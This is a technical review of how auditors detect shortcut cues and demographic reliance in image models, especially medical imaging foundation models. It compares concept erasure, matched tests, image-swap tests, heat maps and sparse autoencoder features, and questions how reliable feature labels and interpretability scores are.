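Suppose a platform's filter wrongly flags 150 of 1,000 safe photographs of women but only 10 of 1,000 safe photographs of men. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) lists what an auditor would want to know, including which cue the model uses, which images the cue affects and how the cue relates to legitimate evidence. The auditor edits the 1,000 photographs of women in several ways and runs the filter again. The invented numbers below show how many photographs the filter would flag under each of three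 explanations.

| Edit | Cue is bare skin | Cue is a woman's face | Cue is a website's watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Cover bare skin with clothing | 15 | 145 | 150 |
| Replace the face with a man's | 145 | 15 | 150 |
| Erase the watermark | 150 | 150 | 15 |

If the cue is the watermark, the developer can erase watermarks from the training images and retrain the filter, or switch off the features that respond to them. The filter should lose little accuracy, because a watermark is not evidence of nudity. If the cue is a woman's face, which is not evidence of nudity either, the filter probably learned it because most of its unsafe training images showed women. The developer should add safe photographs of women and unsafe photographs of men to the training set, then check that the filter still catches unsafe images of both.

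Bare skin needs a different fix because it is real evidence of nudity. Switching off the skin features would reduce the false alarms, but the filter would miss much of the nudity it is supposed to catch. It needs training pictures of swimmers, babies and medical examinations to learn when bare skin is harmless. Adding thousands of photographs of fully dressed women would do little to close the gender gap. Raising the threshold for flagging an image would reduce the false alarms in all three cases, but let more unsafe images through.

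Cues linked to gender can be spread over the whole image, so hair, clothes and body shape may still produce the same score after the auditor replaces the face. If no single edit lowers the count much, the auditor should combine several edits.

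## Does a medical image model read the disease or something that goes with it?

A patient's age and sex are often correlated with disease, so a model could use them in place of signs of illness. An auditor can erase a chest drain from an image, but not age or sex, because they affect the whole image. Researchers testing for this reliance therefore usually change the model's internal vectors instead of the image.

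Those vectors contain a lot of information about the patient. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks can recognise self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a model with three radiologists on 480 chest X-rays, and the model was better at identifying the patient's age, sex and race. Models that detect disease in eye and skin images also encode such attributes, according to *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024).

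Even a model without medical training can encode information about a patient's sex and race. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers that learn to predict one property from a fixed model's vectors. On chest X-rays, their probe for sex reached an AUC of 0.98 with DINOv2, which learned from general images, and 1.00 with RAD-DINO, a version adapted to chest X-rays. For race, the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.78.

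A probe may detect something that goes with an attribute rather than the attribute itself. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but that their weaker predictions of race seemed to come from other characteristics that differed between the groups.

### Encoding without using

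A successful probe shows that a model's features contain the information, but the model's last layer may not use it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with coloured shapes. Suppose a network computes two numbers, p and q, and that colour depends on p + q while shape depends on p − q. A network that learned only to sort colours would still compute both numbers, so a probe could use them to identify shape, even though shape would have no effect on the colour score.

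An earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), plotted the vectors and disease scores of a chest X-ray model. Sex and race formed visible patterns in the vectors but no obvious ones in the scores. A plot can miss a small effect, so this only suggests that the scores don't depend on sex or race.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured the difference on 230,697 X-rays. They tested six foundation models, which are large models that others reuse for many tasks. For each of 24 patient attributes, they removed the part of each model's vectors that a linear formula could predict from the attribute. They then retrained linear classifiers for ten findings and recorded how far the AUC fell, averaged over the six models.

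| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute | Average fall in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex most strongly, yet removing it made almost no difference to their performance. The drop in performance after removing an attribute depended much more on how closely that attribute correlated with the finding among the patients than on how strongly the models encoded it. This correlation explained about half of the variation in the drop.

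The result for heart failure is hard to interpret because heart failure often enlarges the heart and causes fluid to build up in the lungs, and both were among the ten findings. Removing information about heart failure may therefore also remove visible signs of those findings, so Kim and colleagues describe their measure as a statistical association, not as proof of what the model relies on.

### Two explanations for the same loss

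Ritvij Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, proposes a test for this ambiguity. It starts with concept erasure, which removes an attribute's direction from the model's vectors. To find the direction for age, Sharma subtracts the average vector of patients under 60 from that of patients aged 60 or over, and scales the result to length one. If x is an image's vector and d is this direction, erasure gives

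x̃ = x − (x · d) d

For example, if x = (5, 5) and d = (0.6, 0.8), then x · d = 7 and x̃ = (0.8, −0.6). The new vector is perpendicular to d, so nothing remains along the age direction. Sharma removes a direction for sex as well, then trains a new linear classifier to detect the disease. The cost of erasure is

cost = AUC after erasure − AUC before erasure

so a fall from 0.85 to 0.80 is a cost of −0.05.

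Suppose erasing information about age makes a glaucoma classifier worse. The classifier may have learned to give older-looking eyes higher scores because the glaucoma patients in its data were older. Sharma calls this a shortcut, and it could lead the classifier to flag healthy old people. But glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, so erasing age could also erase some of the visible signs of glaucoma. Sharma calls this an overlap.

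*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) presents an earlier method, which varies how strongly a model encodes an attribute and checks whether the model's fairness changes too. Unlike Sharma's test, this method requires retraining the model.

### The matched test

A shortcut helps only if age or sex predicts the disease in the data, whereas an overlap doesn't depend on this. Sharma therefore pairs each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of age, so that age and sex barely predict who is ill. Sharma then retrains the classifier on these pairs and erases age and sex again. The drop in performance from erasing them should disappear if it came from a shortcut and remain if it came from an overlap.

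Removing any two directions can cost some accuracy, so the test needs a baseline. Sharma gives each patient the age and sex of another patient chosen at random, computes new directions from these false records, and erases those instead:

excess = cost with real age and sex − average cost with shuffled age and sex

A clearly negative excess points to an overlap. Since one set of pairs could be unusual, Sharma averages the excess over 20 random pairings.

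The retinal models were RETFound (a vision transformer trained on 1.6 million retinal images), DINOv2 and Dual-IFM (a ResNet-50). Sharma tested them on two collections of eye photographs, ODIR-5K (6,713 eyes, 316 with glaucoma) and PAPILA (420 eyes, 87 with glaucoma). The chest models were RAD-DINO and two sizes of DINOv2. Their X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, with 1,496 cases of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), 3,033 of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 8,000 X-rays without findings.

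| Disease and data | Model | Cost, all patients | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | RETFound | −0.022 | −0.008 | −0.0003 |
| | DINOv2 | −0.008 | +0.001 | −0.0009 |
| | Dual-IFM | −0.021 | −0.003 | +0.0005 |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | RETFound | −0.057 | +0.017 | – |
| | DINOv2 | −0.090 | +0.003 | – |
| | Dual-IFM | −0.032 | +0.010 | – |
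| Cardiomegaly | RAD-DINO | −0.016 | −0.002 | +0.0005 |
| | DINOv2-B | −0.026 | −0.006 | 0.0000 |
| | DINOv2-L | −0.023 | −0.008 | −0.0002 |
| Pleural effusion | RAD-DINO | −0.013 | 0.000 | +0.0004 |
| | DINOv2-B | −0.022 | 0.000 | −0.0004 |
| | DINOv2-L | −0.016 | 0.000 | +0.0003 |

Erasure reduced the AUC in all 12 cases. For PAPILA and pleural effusion, matching on age alone eliminated the excess or made it negligible. The PAPILA classifiers still detected glaucoma in age-matched eyes, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.80, so they had learned signs of the disease as well as age.

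The result for cardiomegaly depends on which variables are matched. After matching on age alone, all three chest models had a negative excess in at least 18 of the 20 pairings, and so did RETFound on ODIR-5K. When Sharma also matched on sex, the excess shrank to within 0.001 of zero. The classifiers had been using sex, which can be predicted almost perfectly from the chest models' vectors. An auditor who matched only on age would have mistaken this effect of sex for a resemblance between the disease and ageing.

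Using a shortcut such as age is not always a mistake. Glaucoma does become more common with age, and a doctor would take that into account. But the strength of the link depends on who is in the data. PAPILA's healthy volunteers are younger than its patients, so a classifier trained on it may rely too much on age in a clinic where the two groups are closer in age. A verdict on whether a model reads the disease therefore applies to the model together with the data used to train the classifier.

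### Does the test give the right answer when it is known?

Sharma checked the test on data constructed to have known answers. One check kept all the ODIR-5K glaucoma eyes but used younger healthy people for comparison, which strengthened the age shortcut by widening the age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. The effect on RETFound across all patients nearly doubled, from −0.030 to −0.058. The excess after age matching hardly changed, from −0.006 to −0.005, as it should if matching removes the influence of the added shortcut.

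In another check, Sharma created an overlap by shifting the vectors of diseased patients along the age direction. With a shift of half a standard deviation, the excess was −0.007 for RETFound on ODIR-5K and −0.024 for DINOv2-L on cardiomegaly. The test detected the overlap but greatly understated it, since erasure changed RETFound's performance on all patients by −0.125. This happened because the classifier recovered much of the erased information from other directions.

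The test also falsely reported an overlap for DINOv2 in three of six attempts when Sharma made up disease labels that depended on age only as a shortcut. The false excess reached −0.005, so Sharma treats anything smaller than 0.005 AUC as too small to resolve. That threshold may be slightly too low, because the false excess reached −0.0061 in a version that allowed an age difference of at most one year.

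After these checks, the evidence for shortcuts is stronger than the evidence against overlaps. Most of the loss disappeared when age and sex no longer predicted the disease, so it depended on that link. But the test could have missed a moderate overlap, and it entirely missed one that Sharma planted in a different way. The evidence is weakest for PAPILA, which yielded only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well.

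Images matched on age and sex can also differ in other ways, such as the camera or hospital used. Sharma asked an ophthalmologist to examine the ten healthy PAPILA eyes with the highest glaucoma scores from RETFound's classifier and the ten with the lowest, without knowing which group each eye was in. The high-scoring group was 15 years older on average, but the size of the hollow in the optic disc, a main sign of glaucoma, was about the same in both groups. Among the photographs with a quality rating, five of the eight high-scoring ones were rated fair or poor, compared with none of the nine low-scoring ones. The classifier may have responded partly to blur, which may be more common in photographs of older people.

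### Fine-tuning and incomplete erasure

Hospitals would probably fine-tune such a model, training some of its own parameters on their data. Sharma did this with the last four of RETFound's 24 layers, three times on each dataset. On PAPILA, the AUC barely changed, from 0.826 to between 0.827 and 0.837, but the correlation between age and the glaucoma score among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.

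On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.827 to about 0.91, and the gain held in age-matched eyes. The correlation with age rose only from 0.11 to about 0.15. ODIR-5K is larger than PAPILA and has a weaker link between age and glaucoma, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Either way, a hospital should repeat the audit after fine-tuning.

Erasure can also leave age information behind. After Sharma erased age, linear probes did no better than chance, but a small neural network could still tell from RETFound's ODIR-5K vectors whether a patient was 60 or over, with an AUC of 0.715 compared with 0.722 before erasure. The matched test therefore shows only what a linear classifier uses, and a more flexible classifier could still use age.

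Even incomplete erasure can narrow the gap in missed diagnoses between age groups. Askari and Golnari erased age, sex and race from the vectors of BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, and measured how often a classifier called sick patients healthy. This rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group before erasure, and 5.4 points higher afterwards. With RAD-DINO, the gap shrank less, from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

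Kim and colleagues, by contrast, removed age and two heart conditions and found that the gaps between age groups did not narrow. They compared each group's AUC, which depends only on how the classifier ranks patients within that group. Askari and Golnari counted errors at a fixed threshold, which can change if erasure raises or lowers a whole group's scores. The two results may therefore be compatible. An auditor should measure the errors that would harm patients instead of inferring them from how strongly the model encodes an attribute. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) also found that strong encoding did not reliably predict which groups a model performed poorly on.

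### Sparse autoencoder features in medical models

Erasure can test only attributes that someone has recorded. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can suggest others, provided that their features are labeled accurately. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 8,192 features on MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. They used the ResNet version of MedCLIP, not a vision transformer. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model from Google, named each feature based on 15 images that activated it most and 15 that activated it moderately. To test each name, they gave it to MedGemma with up to 60 images, half of which activated the feature, and had MedGemma pick out the images that matched the name.

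For 21 features with distinct names, MedGemma was right at least 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did as well on only two of MedCLIP's original neurons. The SAE has 16 times as many features as MedCLIP has neurons in that layer, so comparing totals favours the SAE, but a larger share of its features also scored high. The names included fluid around the right lung, an enlarged heart with congested blood vessels, and a normal chest X-ray. The highest accuracy was 82 per cent, for severe fluid in the lungs together with trapped air.

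Many of these names combine a disease with something that goes with it. One feature's name describes a severe collapsed right lung with "multiple lines/tubes in place", and MedGemma matched it to images with 73 per cent accuracy. The feature could respond to the collapsed lung, the tubes or both. The images that activate it probably contain both, so the matching task can't be used to determine which. No doctor checked the names, and the same model wrote and tested them.

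Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, studied 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans. They trained SAEs on DINOv3 and on BiomedParse, a model for biomedical images, and selected the 100 features from each that seemed most focused on one thing. A larger MedGemma described each feature, and a separate run of the same model ranked five possible descriptions. It ranked the right one first for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected by chance.

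The descriptions covered the type of scan, the angle of the slice, the part of the body and the patient's demographics. The test was fairly easy because the wrong descriptions came from other features chosen at random, and a description of an abdominal CT is easy to tell from one of a head MRI. MedGemma also received the scan's recorded details when it wrote the descriptions, and the judge had the same images. The study shows that SAEs can find anatomical features in these models, but it couldn't test whether they can find features of illness because the dataset contained no diseased patients.

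For Sharma's review, an ophthalmologist looked at the images that most activated each of 19 RETFound SAE features. She did not know why Sharma had chosen the features, and she judged 13 of them to be clinically meaningful. One of those she rejected predicted short-sightedness well but responded to the border of the photograph. She also rejected a cataract feature that responded to haze, although haze may be real evidence of a cataract, which is a clouding of the lens. This was a small review by one specialist, but it tests the labels more directly than MedGemma can.

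RETFound's features did not separate disease from age. Of the 20 features that best predicted glaucoma, seven were also among the 20 that best predicted an age of 60 or over, compared with 0.3 expected by chance. Removing features linked to age or sex did not work well as a fix. It lowered a probe's AUC for sex only from 0.559 to 0.551, but lowered the AUC for macular degeneration from 0.823 to 0.762.

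### Heat maps of blood cells and breast scans

Heat maps are more common in medicine than SAEs, but which heat-map method works best depends on the model. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) compared two methods on microscope images of blood cells and breast ultrasound images. Grad-CAM weights the activations in one layer by the gradient of the category's score and adds them up. Gradient attention rollout follows attention through all the layers and uses gradients to favour the paths that support the category.

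The insertion and deletion tests covered four models: a standard vision transformer (ViT), DINO, DeiT (which learned partly from another network's answers) and Swin (which limits attention to small windows). Each score in the table is the area under the test's curve. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

| Images | Model | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, rollout | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, rollout |
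|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | ViT | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| | DeiT | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| | DINO | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| | Swin | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Breast ultrasound | ViT | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| | DeiT | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| | DINO | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| | Swin | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Barekatain and Glocker conclude that Grad-CAM consistently did better, but this doesn't match their results. Rollout had the better deletion score for ViT and Swin on both kinds of image, and the better insertion score for Swin on blood cells. Grad-CAM with DINO was the best combination on every measure, but DINO classified fewer images correctly than ViT or Swin. On breast scans, it classified 80.8 per cent correctly, compared with 87.2 per cent for ViT and 89.7 per cent for Swin.

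When DINO misclassified one type of white blood cell as another, the map highlighted the nucleus. Barekatain and Glocker infer that the error came from how the model processed the nucleus's shape and texture. This is plausible, but the map would look much the same if the model had responded to the colour of the stain.

### Swapping the X-ray

A vision-language model can answer questions about an X-ray without using the X-ray. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* with 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of which asked whether a patient had a certain finding. They kept each question the same and replaced the X-ray with another patient's, once with the same correct answer and once with the opposite one. A system that reads the finding should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the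 second.

The table shows seven of the eight systems. Balanced accuracy covers only questions that nobody can answer reliably without the image. Always giving the same answer would score 50. The last two columns give the percentage of originally correct answers that changed after each swap.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Changed, same finding (%) | Changed, opposite finding (%) |
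|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO with a linear classifier | 72.2 | 66.0 | 17.7 | 59.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 63.4 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 61.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 57.4 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 48.9 | 13.6 | 15.0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it was reversed, so it responded to the image but not to the finding. The top four systems used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

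MedGemma-27B-text received only the question and still beat two systems that also had the image. On a set of 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8 per cent, higher than all three vision-language models that used the image. A model can score well on a test with only positive cases by habitually answering yes.

Lotfinia and colleagues also covered the region a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 33.5 per cent of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, compared with 15.3 per cent when they covered an equal area elsewhere. The figures were 17.5 and 13.5 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B, and 6.3 and 2.8 per cent for RAD-DINO.

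An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a system ignored the finding, because evidence often remains outside the box. Two radiologists who read 100 of the covered X-rays changed 38.4 and 13.3 per cent of their own correct answers. The boxes were also imprecise. Two radiologists checked 120 of them, and one judged that 58 covered the finding's main location, while the other judged that 47 did. The radiologists were still more accurate than the systems, scoring 86 and 82 per cent on a balanced set of 200 cases, compared with 73 per cent for the best system.

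The swap test is more reliable than covering a region because it needs no boxes, but it can't separate a disease from features that accompany it. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement X-rays only on the finding being tested. A system that detected chest drains instead of collapsed lungs would often change its answer when it should, and so appear to use the image properly. An auditor could fix this by choosing replacements that also match the original on drains, age and sex, as Sharma did with patients.

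## How far can the features and their labels be trusted?

An auditor who switches off the "drain" features in a chest X-ray model to test whether it uses drains relies on the features' labels and on the SAE that found them. If a label is wrong, the test removes something other than drain information. If the SAE missed some of the drain information, the model can keep using drains, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that it doesn't. Most labels start with someone looking at a few images, so they depend on whether people can make sense of those images.

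### Ratings by people

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a blind test of whether SAE features are easier to interpret than the original neurons. For each layer, the researchers made 640 pictures, each summarising what activates one randomly chosen feature or neuron. The researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated pictures as interpretable (1), maybe interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), without knowing whether each showed a feature or a neuron. Both groups found the features significantly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer.

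Ratings were generally lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. The team found that middle-layer features often represent abstract things that take effort to recognise, such as a vanishing point or the narrow space between two objects. A low rating can therefore mean either that a feature has no clear meaning or that its meaning is hard to put into words.

A high rating also doesn't show that the rater's description is right. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners that line up with the patch grid, but doesn't fire when the same corner is split across several patches. Someone who labelled it "corner" from its top images would expect it to fire on many corners that it misses.

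### Automatic scores for labels

Nobody can rate tens of thousands of features by hand, so *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts the autointerpretability score from language models to images. The score measures how well a label predicts which parts of an image activate the feature. If "green vegetation" is the right label, a reader who knows only the label should be able to pick out those parts.

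The team divides each image into a 4 by 4 grid, and a vision-language model describes each square in words. For each feature, they take the ten images that activate it most. A language model receives the descriptions and activations for five of these images and proposes a label. It then uses the label to predict the activation of every square in the other five images and in five random ones, from the descriptions alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so a perfect label scores 1 and a useless one about 0. In one set-up, shuffling the descriptions among the squares reduced the average score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on what the squares show.

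The "green vegetation" label scored 0.76, which is high for this test. But one of the squares used to write the label was described as cloudy sky, and its activation was 6 out of 10, the same as for a square showing a leaf. Either the label leaves something out or the description of the cloudy-sky square was wrong.

To compare the score with human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues had people write labels and predict activations too. The language model tended to predict well on the same images as people did, with a correlation of 0.62. However, the comparison used only 14 images from two features, "branches" and "water", and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The study suggests that the same images are easy for people and the language model, but two features are too few to show that the score ranks features as people would.

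Labels are also hard to test for non-localised features, which can fire away from the evidence for them. The "Despair" feature fired most strongly on bare floor, although the evidence was spilled pills elsewhere in the image. A language model given the correct label but only a description of the floor would predict no activation there, so the wrong label, "floor", could easily score higher.

### When the measures disagree

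Chiaburu and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE on three vision models and three image collections. The third kind, matching pursuit, builds up each vector by adding one feature at a time. They then compared the autointerpretability score with standard measures of SAE quality, including the monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues, which measures how much the images that activate a feature resemble one another. For each kind of SAE, the table averages the results over the nine combinations of model and image collection.

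| SAE | Features active per patch | Variance reproduced | Autointerpretability | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

All three reproduced the model's vectors well, so good reconstruction does not guarantee readable features. Across the 27 SAEs, the only strong correlations were among three measures of sparsity and of the directions' geometry, and two of those three correlations had the opposite sign from what theory predicts. The autointerpretability and monosemanticity scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure.

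These low scores are weak evidence against SAEs in general. Each SAE had 12,288 features, and the ReLU versions used about 6,000 of them at once to rebuild a vector of at most 768 numbers, which is far from sparse. The team also scored only the 200 features with the highest average activation, which may be unusually general.

The disagreement between the two interpretability scores may also come partly from a formula. Pach and colleagues define the monosemanticity score of feature k as

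MSₖ = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where aₙ is the feature's activation on image n, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m, and both sums run over all pairs of different images. Chiaburu and colleagues divide by the number of pairs instead of by Σ aₙaₘ. Suppose a feature fires at full strength on 10 of 1,000 images, all with a similarity of 0.9, and not at all on the rest. The original formula gives 0.9, while the altered one gives about 0.00008. The altered score punishes a feature for being rare, which would explain why the sparsest SAEs came last.

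The original score also has limits. It can separate a clear feature from a muddled one, but it is little help in choosing between two that are similarly clear. In the user study by Pach and colleagues, which put 1,000 questions to 71 people, participants agreed with the score 82.8 per cent of the time overall. They agreed every time when the scores of two sets of images differed by more than 0.8, but only 56.6 per cent of the time when the scores differed by less than 0.1.

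### Testing features against known concepts

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features with concepts that people had labeled in images. They used bird photographs labeled for details such as breast pattern (CUB) and everyday scenes labeled for objects (COCO). For each concept, they looked for up to three features that together fire on the images labeled with it, because an SAE often splits one concept among several features.

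A match can still be a coincidence, so they also used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. A bird's plain breast becomes spotted, for example, or an umbrella disappears from a street scene. They then checked whether the matched features responded:

score = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

Here Δ(added) is the average change in whether the features for the added concept fire, and Δ(removed) is the same average for the removed concept. If the "spotted" features switch on in 40 per cent of the pairs and the "plain" features switch off in 30 per cent, with no changes the other way, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. If the edit changes neither set of features, the score is 0.

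This score fell to nearly zero for an untrained SAE, as it should. The monosemanticity score, however, hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Klotz and colleagues averaged it over all the features in an SAE, although they acknowledge that its inventors designed it for single features. The monosemanticity score may still help to rank features within one SAE, but a good average is little evidence that the SAE has learned anything.

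SAEs that matched the labels better did not always respond better to the edits. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the match generally improved as the SAE grew, up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, three of the four kinds of SAE responded less well at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but they tested only SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features, trained on whole-image vectors from fairly small collections. The best size may be different for an SAE trained on hundreds of millions of patches.

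Their method needs labels for every concept of interest and edits that change only the intended concept. Both are harder to obtain for X-rays than for images of birds.

### Would random features look as good?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raise the more basic doubt that an SAE might pass the usual tests without finding the directions the model uses. They first built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions, about 20 at a time, and made some directions much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE reproduced 71 per cent of the variance in these vectors, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. A medical SAE could likewise reproduce a model's vectors well but have no feature for a rare but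 dangerous sign.

Their other experiments used language models, where the true directions are unknown. They compared ordinary SAEs with three versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. That part was the decoder's directions in two versions and the encoder in the third. The table shows the results for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

| Test | Fully trained | Directions nearly fixed | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
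|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Changing one fact but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Automatically written labels also scored about as well for the nearly fixed version (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90), on a test where guessing would score 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is too strong. The trained SAEs reproduced significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on each of the other two tests in about two thirds of them. Training could also change the nearly fixed directions. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values, which leaves room for a learned part up to 0.6 times the direction's length. In both versions with restricted directions,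 the encoder could still learn when each feature should fire, so it is not surprising that many labels were good. When the encoder was random instead, only about 30 per cent of features had label scores above 0.7.

The result still shows that a high score on these tests is not enough to trust an SAE's features. Korznikov and colleagues describe it as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. In their one comparison on a vision transformer, they informally inspected the images that activated trained and random SAE features in CLIP. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The edited pairs of Klotz and colleagues are better evidence that SAEs for vision models learn something real, although their untrained SAE was an easier baseline to beat than one with a single fixed part.

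### Do the same features come back?

If an SAE found the model's own list of features, training it again should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features on Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30 per cent on Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs were larger.

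Adding more runs increased the share of features found in more than one SAE, but only slowly. With nine SAEs for the small model, about 35 per cent of the features in any one still appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run misses readable features as well as noise. Overlap was lower for larger SAEs and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the model's vectors rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

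Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the vectors and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of how a text is written.

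They also argue that unstable features can reflect something that recurs. For example, a group of related concepts might occupy four dimensions. One run might learn the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. Another might learn (½, ½, ½, ½) and three more directions perpendicular to it, each with entries of ½ or −½. No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any in the other, so the two runs share no features by Paulo and Belrose's rule, even though they cover the same space. Removing all four features would have the same effect in both runs, but removing a single feature would not.

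*Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that in vision models, too, small changes in the data or the starting values can produce drastically different sets of features. It proposes building each feature's direction as a weighted average of real data points, and finds that this makes the directions much more alike across four runs. But *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) objects that the runs in such comparisons began with identical directions, so they would look stable even if training did not tend to bring different starting points together. The method still needs to be tested on runs that begin with different directions.

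Links between features can also be fragile. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest activations, so a tiny change can make a feature just below the cutoff jump from zero to a substantial value. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that switching off one feature in a small language model changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Features entering or leaving the selection made up most of the change in that layer, and graphs that assume a fixed selection omit them. Correcting for this reduced the median error in predicting the next layer's features from 74 to 12 per cent of the true change, but made predictions of the model's output worse. Some of what a graph shows may therefore come from the SAE's cutoff rather than the model. The circuits for vision transformers described earlier also use TopK SAEs, but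 Li tested only language models.

### Invisible changes to the image

Even a stable, well-labelled feature is of limited use if an invisible change to the image can activate it. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) adjusted the pixels of a medical image, within a small limit, until the model's vector for it resembled that of an image with a different diagnosis. They did this with MIL-VT, a vision transformer for eye photographs, and MedViT-L, which combines convolution with attention.

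| Images | Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease (APTOS2019) | MIL-VT | 81.3 | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| Various eye diseases (RFMiD2020) | MIL-VT | 87.2 | 26.0 to 27.0 |
| Blood cells (BloodMNIST) | MedViT-L | 91.1 | 17.8 |
| Skin lesions (DermaMNIST) | MedViT-L | 74.3 | 51.5 |

Accuracy fell by more than 60 percentage points on three of the four collections, and by 22.8 points on the fourth, skin lesions. The altered images had a structural similarity of at least 0.97 to the originals, where 1 means identical. For diabetic eye disease, the altered image's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the target's vector but only 0.34 with the original's vector.

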